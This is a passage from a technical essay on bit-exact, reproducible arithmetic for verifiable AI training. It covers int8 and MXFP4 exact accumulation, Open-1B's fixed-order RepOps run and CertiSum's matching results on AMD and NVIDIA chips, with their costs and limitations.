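If −128 is allowed, the limit drops to 131,071 terms. The longest sums in Open-1B's int8 layers have 16,384 terms, one for each token that a GPU processes at a time, so they can reach at most an eighth of the accumulator's range. A sum over the whole batch of 4.7 million tokens could reach 35 times that range. Open-1B therefore uses integers only within each GPU's portion of the batch and combines the portions in floating point, where the order of addition affects the result.

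An integer accumulator gives the same result in every order, even after an overflow, if it wraps around to the other end of its range. Suppose an 8-bit accumulator adds 100, 100 and −100. The first two numbers make 200, which wraps to −56. Adding −100 makes −156, which wraps back to 100, the correct answer. An accumulator that saturates, or stays at its largest value, holds 127 after the first two numbers and ends at 27, but it ends at 100 if it adds the last two numbers first. Even with wrapping, the answer is wrong if the full sum is out of range. A common standard would therefore have to prohibit saturation and limit the length of the sums.

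Saturation is a practical problem on some x86 processors, the family that Intel and AMD make. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, 2026) describes an instruction that saturates at 16 bits before its results reach the 32-bit accumulator. The instruction multiplies bytes from 0 to 255 by signed bytes and adds the products in pairs. A pair can reach 2 × 255 × 127 = 64,770, almost twice the largest signed 16-bit number.

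Floating-point accumulators can also add integers exactly, but only up to a lower limit than integer accumulators. FP32's limit is 2²⁴, which guarantees an exact result for sums of up to 1,040 products of int8 numbers.

### Turning a network's numbers into integers

A network's parameters and intermediate values are fractions of very different sizes. To quantize them, a program chooses a scale factor s, also called the step size, and replaces each number x with q, the integer nearest to x/s. The original number is then approximately s × q. If q would be above 127 or below −127, the program sets it to 127 or −127 respectively.

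Suppose a layer has the inputs 0.50, −1.27 and 0.013 and the parameters 0.30, 0.10 and −0.42. With a step of 0.01 for the inputs and 0.005 for the parameters, the program gets:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input as an integer | 50 | −127 | 1 |
| Parameter as an integer | 60 | 20 | −84 |
| Product | 3,000 | −2,540 | −84 |

The products add up to 376 in any order. Multiplying that sum by the two step sizes gives 376 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.0188, while the original numbers give 0.01754. The error comes from rounding 0.013 to 0.01. Two chips that start from the same integers will make exactly the same error.

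The program can move the scale factors outside the sum only because all the terms share them. If the scale changed partway through, the program would have to rescale the partial sums and combine them, usually in floating point.

Quantization also uses floating-point arithmetic to compute the step, divide by it, round, and later convert the integer sum back. Most of these operations handle each number separately, so for them a common rule only has to fix how each operation rounds. The step itself can be harder to standardize. Taking the largest value in a list gives the same answer in any order, but Open-1B bases its parameter steps on an average, which requires a long sum whose result can depend on the order of addition. If two chips computed different averages, every output that used them could differ, even though the integer arithmetic was exact.

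Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra tested how much integers help in practice by running trained image networks on Raspberry Pi computers with three ARM processor designs. They ran a small network on 1,000 images with two software back ends on the same processor. In FP32, the outputs differed on every image, and on average only 15 of the 23 stored significand bits agreed. The int8 version gave identical bytes with both back ends and on all three designs. They then ran two larger networks on 500 images each, on processors that use different instructions for int8 products, and every 32-bit sum and every output matched. They explain that integer inputs make each layer's sums exact, and that quantizing again between layers gives the next layer integer inputs too. The tests used only small processors from one family and did not cover training or matrix units from different makers.

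Some researchers have removed floating point from training. NITI (Wang and colleagues, 2020) stored every parameter and intermediate value as an integer. Eight bits were enough for small image collections, but the much larger ImageNet needed 16-bit integers to accumulate changes to the parameters. An 8-bit parameter can't record a change smaller than half the gap between adjacent values, and most changes late in training are very small. Ghaffari and colleagues (2022) used integers for the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimizer in several kinds of image network, including transformers, which language models also use. Open-1B uses integers to train a language model but keeps much of each training step in floating point.

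### Int8 on new chips

NVIDIA has largely removed fast int8 arithmetic from the B300 (Blackwell Ultra), one of its newest data-center chips. The B300 performs up to 0.15 quadrillion int8 operations a second, compared with 4.5 quadrillion for the earlier B200, according to Verda's *NVIDIA B300 vs B200 complete GPU comparison to date*. The older H100's peak int8 rate is about 13 times the B300's. *Spec Sheets Are Not Kernels* (Chen, 2026) finds that 8-bit floating point is about 30 times as fast as int8 on the B300, whereas the two are equally fast on the B200 and the H200.

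NVIDIA describes the B300's matrix units as optimized for 8-bit, 6-bit and 4-bit floating point. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* (2025) reports that NVIDIA reduced int8 performance to get up to 50% more throughput in NVFP4, its own 4-bit format. Other new chips have kept int8. The RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU of the same generation, handles int8 as fast as 8-bit floating point. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (Kang, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that int8 is the fastest format for the matrix hardware in Apple's M5 GPUs.

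An exact integer product has only one correct answer, so a chip without a fast int8 unit can get the same bits by another method. The B300, for example, can use its BF16 matrix unit, because BF16 holds every int8 number exactly. The unit adds the products in FP32, so the program has to divide each sum into segments of about 1,024 terms to stay below the limit of 1,040, then add the segment totals as integers. The BF16 unit's peak rate is 2.25 quadrillion operations a second, half the B200's int8 rate.

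Hayashi, Hoshino and colleagues (2026), in *AWE*, use the 4-bit unit instead. A 4-bit floating-point number can take only 15 values. Doubled to remove the fractions, they are 0, ±1, ±2, ±3, ±4, ±6, ±8 and ±12. An int8 number therefore needs several of them, much as a large decimal number needs several digits. In base 13, for example,

127 = 1 × 169 − 3 × 13 − 3.

Every int8 number fits into three such digits. Multiplying each digit of one number by each digit of the other takes nine 4-bit products, the method in earlier work by the same group. AWE needs six. If a₀ and a₁ are two digits of one number and b₀ and b₁ are two digits of the other, then

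a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ = (a₀ + a₁)(b₀ + b₁) − a₀b₀ − a₁b₁.

The program needs a₀b₀ and a₁b₁ anyway, so it gets both cross terms from one extra product. Three digits make three such pairs, for a total of three plain products and three products of sums. But the format has gaps, so the sum of two storable digits may not be storable, as with 2 + 3 = 5. Hayashi and colleagues searched by computer for place values that avoid the gaps and found that 1, 29 and 37 work in place of 1, 13 and 169.

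With these place values, sums remain exact up to 116,508 terms, so the program rarely has to split them. Six products at the B300's 4-bit peak rate take the same time as one BF16 product. On the B200, the method would reach only a third of the int8 unit's speed. Hayashi and colleagues calculated these rates from published specifications and left out the time to split the numbers and reassemble the results. Both substitutes depend on the matrix unit keeping all 24 bits of FP32 in its accumulator, which the parties would have to test.

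Some conversions go the other way. Kang and colleagues compute with MXFP4 parameters on int8 units. Doubling the 4-bit values turns them into integers, the largest of which is 12. Three more doublings make 96, which still fits in int8. A row of parameters can therefore be stored as int8 numbers with a single scale if its shared exponents differ by no more than three. The method applies to finished models, but it shows that parties whose chips work best with different formats could sometimes compute the same exact sums.

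### Open-1B's integers and floating-point numbers

Donaghy and colleagues released Open-1B in September 2026. It has 1.61 billion parameters in 24 layers and trained on 400 billion tokens of web pages, program code and scientific text. The 48 GPUs were NVIDIA H100s, in six rented Google Cloud machines with eight each. Donaghy and colleagues chose int8 for speed, because reproducible BF16 would have taken about 1.6 times as long. A training step mixes several kinds of arithmetic:

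| Part of the step | Arithmetic |
|---|---|
| Matrix products in the feed-forward layers and the layers before and after attention, forward and backward | int8, with 32-bit integer sums |
| Weighted average of values in attention, forward | int8 products |
| Attention scores and the weights derived from them | Higher-precision floating point |
| Attention, backward | BF16, with one gradient summed in 64-bit fixed point |
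| Token table, and the final layer that scores the vocabulary | BF16 |
| Normalization and loss | FP32 |
| Sums of gradients across the batch | FP32 |
| Optimizer | FP32, with parameters rounded to BF16 after each step |

The final layer, which uses floating point, has about 263 million parameters and the int8 layers have 1.08 billion, so about a fifth of the multiplications by parameters happen in floating point. The floating-point products have to be added in RepOps's fixed order. The terms of the 64-bit fixed-point sum in attention can be added in any order, because a fixed-point number is an integer multiplied by a constant unit, as in the MOM6 ocean model.

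Gradients are hard to quantize because a few are much larger than the rest. If the step size must cover the largest value, the small ones all round to a few levels near zero. Before quantizing, Open-1B applies a Walsh–Hadamard rotation, which replaces a group of numbers with scaled sums and differences of them. For example, (8, 0, 0, 0) becomes (4, 4, 4, 4). Rotating both matrices in a multiplication along the dimension being summed over leaves the exact product unchanged, but makes their entries more even, which reduces rounding error. This reduced the error in the parameters' gradients from about 5% to about 1%.

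### Two instabilities in int8 training

Low precision caused two problems during development, and both fixes had to be reproducible. In one case, the gradient began to grow slowly after about 116 billion tokens. Donaghy and colleagues found that the int8 version of attention's backward pass returned a gradient of zero for the queries, the vectors used to look up earlier tokens. An adjustable multiplier in the query normalization then kept growing to compensate.

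The growth stopped after the developers added a scale factor to the gradient kernels and removed the multiplier. Numbers smaller than half a step round to zero, and scaling them up first would prevent that. In the released run, attention's backward pass uses BF16 instead of int8.

The other problem appeared after only about 2,000 steps, when the gradient of the first layers exceeded 1,000 while the rest of the network trained normally. The researchers replaced one component at a time, including the fixed order of additions and the data order, but the problem persisted until they replaced the quantized layers with BF16 ones.

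The cause was learned step-size quantization, which treats the step as a trainable parameter. Updates from the optimizer, AdamW, depend little on the size of a gradient, so even a tiny gradient can move the step steadily if its direction stays the same. Once the step is larger than the parameters, nearly all of them round to the same few levels. Rounding noise then dominates the gradients and pushes the step further away from a suitable value. Donaghy and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers missed this problem because developers normally use the technique for short fine-tuning runs, in which parameters change little.

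They stopped training the step and instead recomputed it from the current parameters w at every training step:

s = 2 × mean(|w|) / √127.

The int8 range then covers parameters up to about 22 times the average size. The calculation adds about 2% to the time per step, while turning quantization off would have added about 70%. Stochastic rounding is a more common remedy for unstable low-precision training. It rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. The prover and verifier could use it only if they drew the same random numbers for every rounding.

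The released run was stable. Its software skips five updates whenever the gradient's length exceeds 5, which happened twice in 80,957 steps. This rule can make an approximate replay diverge from the original run. If the prover's chip computed a length of 4.9999 and the verifier's computed 5.0001, the prover would update the model and the verifier would skip. Bit-identical arithmetic prevents this because both chips compute the same length.

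### Conventions for the floating-point operations

RepOps generally adopts the behaviour of the least capable chip it supports. Apple's GPUs treat subnormal inputs and results as zero, so RepOps does the same on every chip.

It also forbids fused multiply-add everywhere, the opposite of ReproFuse's rule. Both rules give matching bits, but forbidding fusion is slower outside the matrix unit. NVIDIA counts each fused instruction as two operations in its figure of 67 trillion FP32 operations a second for the H100, so separate instructions can reach at most half that rate.

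Division also needs a convention. An ordinary processor divides a list of numbers by 6 with correct rounding, while NVIDIA's software multiplies by a precomputed value of 1/6. The results can differ in the last bit unless the divisor is a power of two. Open-1B averages over six portions of the batch and six machines, so the difference could have affected every step. RepOps multiplies by the precomputed value on every chip.

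RepOps generates random numbers with a counter-based generator, which calculates each number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. A conventional generator must produce the earlier numbers first, and GPUs split that work in different ways. Open-1B uses the counter-based generator to set its initial parameters. It does not use dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of the network during training, so the forward and backward passes need no random numbers.

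### One data stream for any cluster size

A verifier with one GPU has to process the same text in the same order as the prover's 48 GPUs. Open-1B defines this order before dividing the work among GPUs. One random generator determines which source supplies the next document. Others shuffle the files within each source and the documents within each file. Their seeds depend only on the run's seed, the fixed names and numbers that identify the source and file, and the number of passes through the source.

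Python's built-in hash function gives a different value for the same name in each process, so Donaghy and colleagues hash names with the standard SHA-256 function instead. The software joins the documents into one long stream and cuts it into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, so 4,096 predictions need 4,097 tokens.

The software assigns windows to GPUs only after that. With R GPUs, GPU r takes every window whose number leaves remainder r when divided by R. The cluster can therefore grow or shrink without changing the stream. Each checkpoint includes a small record of the position in the stream, and this record is the same for any number of GPUs.

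### Fixed gradient sums

The 48 GPUs combine their gradients in three stages:

1. Each GPU adds the gradients from its six portions of the batch, one after another.
2. Within a machine, the eight GPUs first exchange pieces of their gradients without adding anything. Each then adds the pieces it has received in order of GPU number.
3. The six machines add their totals in pairs: ((m₁ + m₂) + (m₃ + m₄)) + (m₅ + m₆).

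Replacing NVIDIA's usual communication library with a fixed-order version slowed the exchange between machines. With six machines, the fixed-order version took 2.8 seconds to combine a test block of 804 megabytes per GPU, compared with 0.8 seconds for NVIDIA's library. With two machines, it took only 13% longer. Pairwise addition works best when the number of machines is a power of two, since six machines need extra rounds of communication to merge the leftover pair.

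This fixes the order for one layout, but a different layout can produce different bits. If 24 GPUs had processed the batch, each would have added 12 portions instead of six, and the partial sums would have rounded differently. Donaghy and colleagues describe the replay as bit-exact on any number of devices, because it imitates the original 48 GPUs. The verifier therefore has to know the prover's layout as well as the data and the program.

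The published description of stage three is ambiguous when the number of machines isn't a power of two and the pairing leaves blocks of different sizes. The text describes starting with the largest block, but the printed algorithm starts with the smallest. The order makes no difference with six machines, which leave only two blocks, but with seven, three blocks remain and the two orders can give different bits. Donaghy and colleagues' code would settle this, but an engineer working only from the text could follow it correctly and still write a program whose results didn't match.

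### Hashes and the replay of one step

After every step, each GPU hashes its share of the data, parameters, gradients and optimizer state. Donaghy and colleagues publish these hashes so that others can check individual steps. Hashing takes about six seconds per step regardless of the number of machines, because the amount each GPU hashes depends on the number of GPUs in its machine. It took 5% of the running time on one machine and 21% on six, because the rest of each step ran faster on six. The software copies the data to the host processor to hash it, and Donaghy and colleagues expect to eliminate nearly all of the hashing time by hashing on the GPU instead.

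To replay a step on one device, the audit software does the work of the 48 GPUs one at a time. For each GPU, it runs the six portions that belonged to that GPU and adds their gradients. After every eighth GPU, it has one machine's total. It combines these totals in the original pairs as soon as both members of a pair are ready, and it can store waiting totals on disk. Finally, it updates the parameters and hashes the result. A small computer can therefore replay the step without holding 48 sets of gradients in memory.

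It takes much longer, though. One machine with eight H100s processed 42,100 tokens a second without hashing. At that rate per GPU, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes for a step in the main stage of training, and almost two and a half years for the whole run. The public checkpoints are 100 steps apart, so checking the last step before a checkpoint requires replaying the 99 steps before it as well, which would take about a day on one H100 and longer on consumer hardware.

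### What the run cost

Donaghy and colleagues timed the same model and recipe in three versions, without hashing. The table gives thousands of tokens per second:

| Machines | PyTorch, BF16 | RepOps, BF16 | RepOps, int8 | PyTorch's speed relative to RepOps int8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288 | 23.6 | 42.1 | 6.8 × |
| 2 | 534 | 46.8 | 82.7 | 6.5 × |
| 4 | 923 | 91.8 | 159.7 | 5.8 × |
| 6 | 1,136 | 129.1 | 217.5 | 5.2 × |

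On one machine, reproducible BF16 was 12.2 times slower than PyTorch, and int8 reduced the factor to 6.8. On six machines, the factor fell to 5.2 because the cluster's network was slow and PyTorch spent proportionally more time waiting for it, not because RepOps became more efficient. On a faster network, the six-machine factor would probably be closer to 6.8. Hashing slowed training further. The actual run hashed every step and reached 169,400 tokens a second, 6.7 times slower than PyTorch on the same six machines.

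Another measure is hardware utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the model's arithmetic. Open-1B's was about 5%, measured against the H100's BF16 peak. PyTorch reached 40.5% on one machine and 26.6% on six.

At the H100's peak int8 rate, the int8 matrix products would take less than 2% of the time per step. The rest goes to floating-point work, conversions between formats and kernels that run far below peak speed. If RepOps computes the final layer with ordinary FP32 instructions, that layer alone takes about a quarter of the time. The factor of five to seven therefore reflects the performance of this software, and better kernels might lower it considerably.

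Int8 also made the model worse. After 400 billion tokens, its loss was about 0.2 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) higher than the BF16 version's in PyTorch. This means the int8 model gave the correct next token about 18% less probability on average (as a geometric mean). The fixed order of additions probably didn't cause the gap, since it only changes how the last bits round.

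Closing the gap in loss may take more compute than the slowdown suggests. Donaghy and colleagues fitted curves to the loss during training, and on those curves a further drop of 0.2 would take four to five times as many tokens. That is a crude extrapolation, and a better int8 recipe might narrow the gap. But if a treaty required this arithmetic, a laboratory would have to account for the extra training as well as the slower steps.

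Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size. OLMo had trained on ten times as much text, and Donaghy and colleagues say they used less partly because the software was slow.

### Who has checked the run

All the measurements come from Gensyn, which has a commercial interest in verifiable computation. Since Arun and colleagues presented Verde, the company has built other products on RepOps. *Introducing REE* (Ortega, Decker and Boneville) describes software that issues a receipt with each language model answer, so that another party can rerun the request and compare the results.

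Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing* describes betting markets in which such a model decides the outcome. Part of the trading fees goes to buying back the network's digital token. Gensyn also builds "auditable AI models". These commercial interests give outsiders more reason to test the claim of identical bits than to trust it. They don't make the reported figures wrong, however, and the figures include a slowdown and a weaker model, which don't flatter Gensyn.

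The evidence for that claim is limited, even though the data, checkpoints and hashes have been published. Donaghy and colleagues list NVIDIA's GPUs, Apple's GPUs and ordinary x86 and ARM processors as supported, but report no completed replay of a training step on any of them. The hashes they compared after restarts came from the same cluster. As Rhyner and colleagues note, the paper also claims reproducibility for any number of devices but reports no replay on a different number. No outside group appears to have published a replay.

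Donaghy and colleagues call Gensyn's RepOps library "proprietary", which would limit what an outside replay with it could show. If the prover and verifier run the same closed library, a match shows only that its versions for different chips agree, not that the library follows the published rules or that another team could write one that produces the same bits. A treaty might also have to cover chips that are not on Gensyn's list, such as AMD's GPUs.

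## CertiSum: exact sums in 4-bit training on AMD and NVIDIA chips

CertiSum, the system that Rhyner and colleagues built for 4-bit training, returns the exact sum of the 4-bit products, rounded once at the end. So, unlike the software behind Open-1B, it requires neither a fixed order of additions nor a record of the layout. It can be fast because the chips' matrix units often add such short numbers without rounding.

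### MXFP4 and what its specification leaves open

*OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* (Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues, 2023), written on behalf of seven companies including AMD, Intel, Microsoft and NVIDIA, defines the MXFP4 format. MXFP4 stores numbers in blocks of 32. Each block has 32 four-bit elements and one 8-bit scale, an average of 4.25 bits per number, and each number equals its element times the scale. An element can be 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6, and the scale is a power of two from 2⁻¹²⁷ to 2¹²⁷.

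To convert a block of ordinary numbers, the specification's basic method finds the largest power of two that does not exceed the block's largest magnitude, and divides it by 4 to get the scale. Suppose the largest magnitude in a block is 0.9, and the block also contains 0.3 and −0.05. The power of two is 0.5, so the scale is 0.125. Dividing 0.9 by the scale gives 7.2, which is out of range, so the element becomes 6 and stands for 0.75. The other two numbers become 0.25 and −0.0625.

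The specification also permits other methods. To avoid cutting off the largest number, a chipmaker could use a scale of 0.25, and the same three numbers would become 1, 0.25 and 0. Two compliant chips can therefore start with different 4-bit numbers.

AMD and NVIDIA chips can also produce different sums from the same numbers, because the specification leaves the internal precision and the order of operations to the chipmaker. It recommends an FP32 result but does not require one.

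Matrix units differ in practice. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, reconstructed the arithmetic of eleven NVIDIA GPUs by comparing the GPUs' results on test numbers with those of a software model. With 8-bit floating-point inputs, the H100's matrix unit aligns 32 products with the largest one and keeps 13 binary places after the point. The newer B200 keeps 25. If the largest product is 4,096 and another is 0.25, the H100 loses the 0.25 and the B200 keeps it.

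### When no addition rounds

Doubling the MXFP4 elements turns them into whole numbers no larger than 12. A row of a matrix usually spans many blocks with different scales, so CertiSum uses half the row's smallest scale as a common unit, ignoring blocks that contain only zeros. Every number in the row is then a whole multiple of that unit. Let aₖ and bₖ be the whole numbers for two rows that the chip multiplies together. No FP32 addition rounds if

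T = Σ |aₖbₖ| < 2²⁴.

Every partial sum lies between −T and T regardless of the order of the additions, and FP32 can represent every whole number in that range. The condition uses absolute values because a sum that ends near zero can have much larger partial sums. A second condition limits the size of the unit so that no result overflows or becomes subnormal.

If all the scales in a row are equal, the largest possible product is 12 × 12 = 144, so a sum of up to 116,508 terms always stays within the limit of 2²⁴ − 1. If the scales in each row vary by a factor of 16, the whole numbers can reach 12 × 16 = 192 and their products 36,864. Only 455 terms are then certain to fit, fewer than the 2,048 in a typical sum in Open-1B.

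In the worst case, every product has the largest possible size, which is rare in real data. When Rhyner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text, 24 bits were enough for 99.2% of the matrix outputs in any order of addition. CertiSum checks the actual numbers and does the extra work only where it might be necessary, while a method that ignores the data has to allow for the worst case every time.

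### Three checks of rising cost

Computing T for an output takes as much arithmetic as computing the output itself, so CertiSum begins with a cheaper upper bound. While it converts a row to MXFP4, it records the sum of the absolute values (L), the largest absolute value (M) and the sum of the squares (Q). For any two rows,

T ≤ min(LₐM_b, MₐL_b, √(QₐQ_b)).

The first bound holds because no number in row b is larger than M_b, and the second follows from the same argument with the rows swapped. The third is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Each row contributes to many outputs, so recording the statistics adds little overhead. The check takes the same few operations however long the sum is.

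If the bound is 2²⁴ or more, CertiSum can compute the same three bounds for each 32-element block and add them up. If that also fails, it can compute T itself by repeating the matrix product with all the signs made positive.

A small example shows why the second check is tighter. Suppose that blocks have two elements and that the accumulator can hold only whole numbers below 32:

| | Block 1 | Block 2 |
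|---|---|---|
| Row a | 12, 8 | 1, 0 |
| Row b | 1, 0 | 12, 8 |

For whole rows, the first two bounds are both 21 × 12 = 252 and the third is √(209 × 209) = 209, so the first check fails. Computed block by block, the third bound is √(208 × 1) + √(1 × 208), or about 28.8, which passes. The true value of T is 24.

The third check runs on the same matrix unit, so its result may be rounded, but rounding cannot make it pass wrongly. If T is below 2²⁴, the unit computes it exactly. If T is 2²⁴ or more, the growing total must reach 2²⁴, which FP32 can hold exactly, so rounding cannot push the total back below it. When the unit delivers its result in BF16, CertiSum allows a margin of 1/128 for the final rounding.

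### Recomputing and merging sums

An output that fails the checks may still be correct, but CertiSum recomputes it from the same 4-bit numbers. There are three ways to do this:

- **In pieces.** The matrix unit adds up pieces of the sum that are short enough to pass the check, and the software merges them.
- **In 64-bit floating point.** The 53-bit significand leaves much more room, and the software first checks that no partial sum can exceed it.
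- **In a long accumulator.** Eighteen 32-bit words cover the full range of MXFP4 products. CertiSum uses this method when the other two fail their own checks.

CertiSum uses these exact methods from the start for matrix products that rarely pass, namely those in attention and nearly all the parameter gradients. These products account for 46% to 68% of the matrix arithmetic in a training step, and the native route handles the rest. The native route is most useful in the forward pass, where it covered 89% to 99% of the linear layers' outputs, and fewer than 1% of those needed recomputing.

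CertiSum also has to merge partial sums when a sum is split across several GPUs. Each GPU keeps its part as a whole number in the common unit, and the software adds the parts as 32-bit integers or 64-bit floating-point numbers after checking that they fit. It must not round until the merge is complete. If one GPU holds 16,777,217 and another −16,777,216, the total is 1, but rounding the first number to FP32 before the addition gives 0.

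The way work is divided among GPUs could also change the 4-bit numbers. If each GPU formed blocks from its own part of a matrix, a different division would produce blocks with different scales. CertiSum instead forms blocks by position in the whole matrix (0 to 31, 32 to 63 and so on), and GPUs may divide the matrix only at multiples of 32. Tokens may also be divided only at multiples of 32, because the gradient of a parameter is a sum over tokens.

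For a matrix product, the rule is to take the exact sum of the 4-bit products and round it once to the nearest FP32 number. If the software needs a BF16 result, it rounds that FP32 number again. The prover's chip and the verifier's chip can compute the same output by different methods and still get the same bits. The verifier has to use the same block boundaries as the prover but does not need to know how many GPUs the prover had.

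### Attention and the remaining operations

Attention weights are exponentials of the tokens' scores. Ordinary fast software measures these scores against the highest one found so far. CertiSum instead fixes a reference for each token in advance, based on the scales of the first block of scores and the block that contains the token itself. It discards blocks whose scale is far below the reference, which limits the range of the remaining numbers. Neither step depends on how the GPUs divide the work.

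CertiSum then converts the weights and values to MXFP4, computes the weighted sum and the sum of the weights exactly, merges both across GPUs and rounds the quotient once. To round correctly, the software takes the midpoint between the two FP32 numbers nearest the quotient, multiplies it by the denominator and compares the product with the numerator.

The 4-bit format also makes exponentials easier to standardize. Once the scale is fixed, a weight can take only eight values, so the chip only has to determine which of seven thresholds it exceeds. CertiSum makes these comparisons directly on NVIDIA's GPU and uses the built-in exponential instruction on AMD's. The researchers checked that this instruction gives the same 4-bit codes for every input that can occur.

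Other operations need their own conventions. CertiSum uses shared lookup tables for the activation function and for encoding token positions, and specifies each rounding in the loss and the optimizer. The loss uses a correctly rounded exponential and logarithms computed on the host processor. These operations take little of the running time, but a single differing bit in one of them would prevent the results from matching.

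### The same bits on two makers' chips

Rhyner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on web text for 200 steps on AMD's MI350X and NVIDIA's GB200, using one GPU and then four. They repeated the test on The Stack v3, a collection of program code. With CertiSum, the losses on the two chips were bit-identical at every step on both datasets. Fingerprints of the data inside each step also matched, as did hashes of the final parameters and optimizer state. With the vendors' own 4-bit libraries, the median gap in loss between the chips was 0.75% on web text and 1.19% on code, and the largest gap on code was 20.10%.

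However, the four-GPU runs were an easy test of layout, because they divided the outputs of each matrix product among the GPUs but never split a sum. The vendors' libraries also passed this part of the test, giving the same losses with four GPUs as with one on each make of chip.

The researchers split sums in a separate experiment that used only AMD GPUs. Every 40 steps, they stopped the run and resumed it with a different layout:

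1. One GPU
2. Four GPUs that shared the batch
3. Two GPUs that shared each sequence of text
4. Four GPUs that shared the matrices
5. Two GPUs that shared the batch

CertiSum's losses matched those of an uninterrupted one-GPU run at all 200 steps, and its saved parameters and optimizer states matched a one-GPU control. A non-exact version diverged after the first change of layout.

Together, the two experiments suggest that a verifier with one NVIDIA GPU could replay a run split across several AMD GPUs. They are weaker evidence for the reverse case, because neither experiment split a sum across NVIDIA GPUs.

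CertiSum also gave consistent results in inference, which matters for replaying reinforcement learning. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B 32 general-knowledge questions on AMD GPUs, one at a time and then in batches of four. CertiSum gave the same answers with one GPU and with four, and the probabilities behind them matched to the last bit. PyTorch's deterministic mode in BF16 changed three answers when the questions were batched on one GPU and seven when four GPUs shared the work.

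### How much slower training becomes

Rhyner and colleagues measured CertiSum's slowdown against their own non-exact version, which has the same structure but uses ordinary 4-bit matrix products and attention. They timed three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on one to four MI350X GPUs. With larger inputs, CertiSum added 11.8% to 60.5% to the time per step. The increase was greater with smaller inputs, at 15.4% to 77.3%, probably because each matrix product has a fixed overhead for the checks.

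The table shows CertiSum's time per step divided by each alternative's. The BF16 columns use the faster of the researchers' own program and torchtitan, a PyTorch training system.

| Model and GPUs | Tokens per step | Non-exact MXFP4 | BF16 | Deterministic BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, one GPU | 16,384 | 1.57 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, four GPUs sharing the batch | 65,536 | 1.16 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
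| Llama-3.1-8B, four GPUs sharing the matrices | 16,384 | 1.12 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base, four GPUs sharing the matrices | 16,384 | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, one GPU | 4,096 | 1.48 | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base, four GPUs sharing the matrices | 4,096 | 1.72 | 1.36 | 1.34 |

A laboratory that trains in BF16 could therefore switch to CertiSum without losing speed on larger inputs, if it accepted 4-bit arithmetic. The comparison with the non-exact version is more relevant for a laboratory that already trains in MXFP4. But that version is not a chipmaker's fastest software, so CertiSum's true slowdown could be greater. The researchers published no timings for the GB200.

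Results on other chips may be worse, because one of the exact methods uses 64-bit floating point. Mazumder, Calotoiu and Hoefler (2026), in *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need*, note that 64-bit speed has declined on recent AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, and single out NVIDIA's B300.

The slowdown also depends on the data. Switching from web text to program code lengthened CertiSum's steps by 16% to 22%, while step times for the non-exact version and BF16 changed by less than 0.5%. Most of the increase came from checks, recomputation and exact products. A verifier who converts chip-hours into work would therefore have to account for the kind of text the prover used, as well as the model and the number of tokens.

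### An assumption about the matrix unit

CertiSum assumes that the matrix unit returns the exact result whenever FP32 can represent it. For this to hold, the unit's adder, which sums several products at once, has to keep at least 24 significant bits. The H100's adder for 8-bit inputs keeps only 13 binary places, and with an adder like that, CertiSum could accept a wrong result as exact. Rhyner and colleagues therefore say the assumption needs testing on each type of chip.

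Published tests come close to covering the two GPUs in the experiment, the B200 and the MI350X, but do not fully cover either. Mazumder and colleagues, who use the same property to multiply 64-bit numbers with low-precision units, pushed the B200's accumulator to 2²⁴ and found every bit correct, but they used 8-bit inputs. Khattak and Mikaitis also left out the B200's 4-bit formats. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) reports that the 4-bit path accumulates in FP32, but this does not show how many bits the adder keeps while aligning the products. For AMD, *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) covers generations up to the MI300X, the one before the MI350X.

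Tests are needed because the chipmakers' documentation can be incomplete or wrong. According to Mazumder and colleagues, NVIDIA's manual guarantees at least FP32 precision for these additions on the RTX PRO 6000 but gives no guarantee for the B200 and B300. Chips from the earlier Ada generation had the same guarantee but did not meet it.

The matching training runs are indirect evidence that both GPUs meet the assumption. If one had dropped bits that the other kept, the results would probably have differed within 200 steps. But a failure that occurs only on unusual inputs could have gone unnoticed, so a treaty verifier would want tests designed to trigger it.

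### Scaling up to a full training run

At 4,096 tokens per step, each cross-vendor run processed about 819,000 tokens, roughly a sixth of what Open-1B processed in a single step of its main stage. The runs also started from a finished base model. The early steps of training from random parameters might produce a different spread of scales and therefore a different number of failed checks. In the four-GPU runs, every GPU held a full copy of the parameters and the optimizer state, which is impossible for the largest models. For comparison, *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) reports MXFP4 training speeds for a 671-billion-parameter model on 256 GPUs.

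Two hundred steps are too few to show whether the finished model would be as good as one trained in BF16. According to *Training LLMs with MXFP4*, simply replacing BF16 with MXFP4 makes a model significantly worse. Stochastic rounding and randomized rotations nearly closed the gap in the paper's tests on models with up to 6.7 billion parameters.

*Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware* (2026) suggests that the prover and verifier might not need shared random numbers. In full training of Llama 3.1-8B, most of the harm came from computing the parameters' gradients in 4 bits. A fixed rotation stabilized the training, while stochastic rounding and randomized rotations did not. The rotation happens before the numbers are converted to 4 bits, so a common rule would also have to specify the rotation's rounding.

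Chipmakers are also promoting different 4-bit formats. AMD introduced what it calls a production-ready MXFP4 training recipe in its submission to MLPerf Training v6.0, an industry benchmark. NVIDIA's GPUs support both MXFP4 and NVIDIA's own NVFP4, which uses blocks of 16 values and 8-bit floating-point scales that need not be powers of two. Rhyner and colleagues expect their method to extend to NVFP4 with new bounds and kernels.

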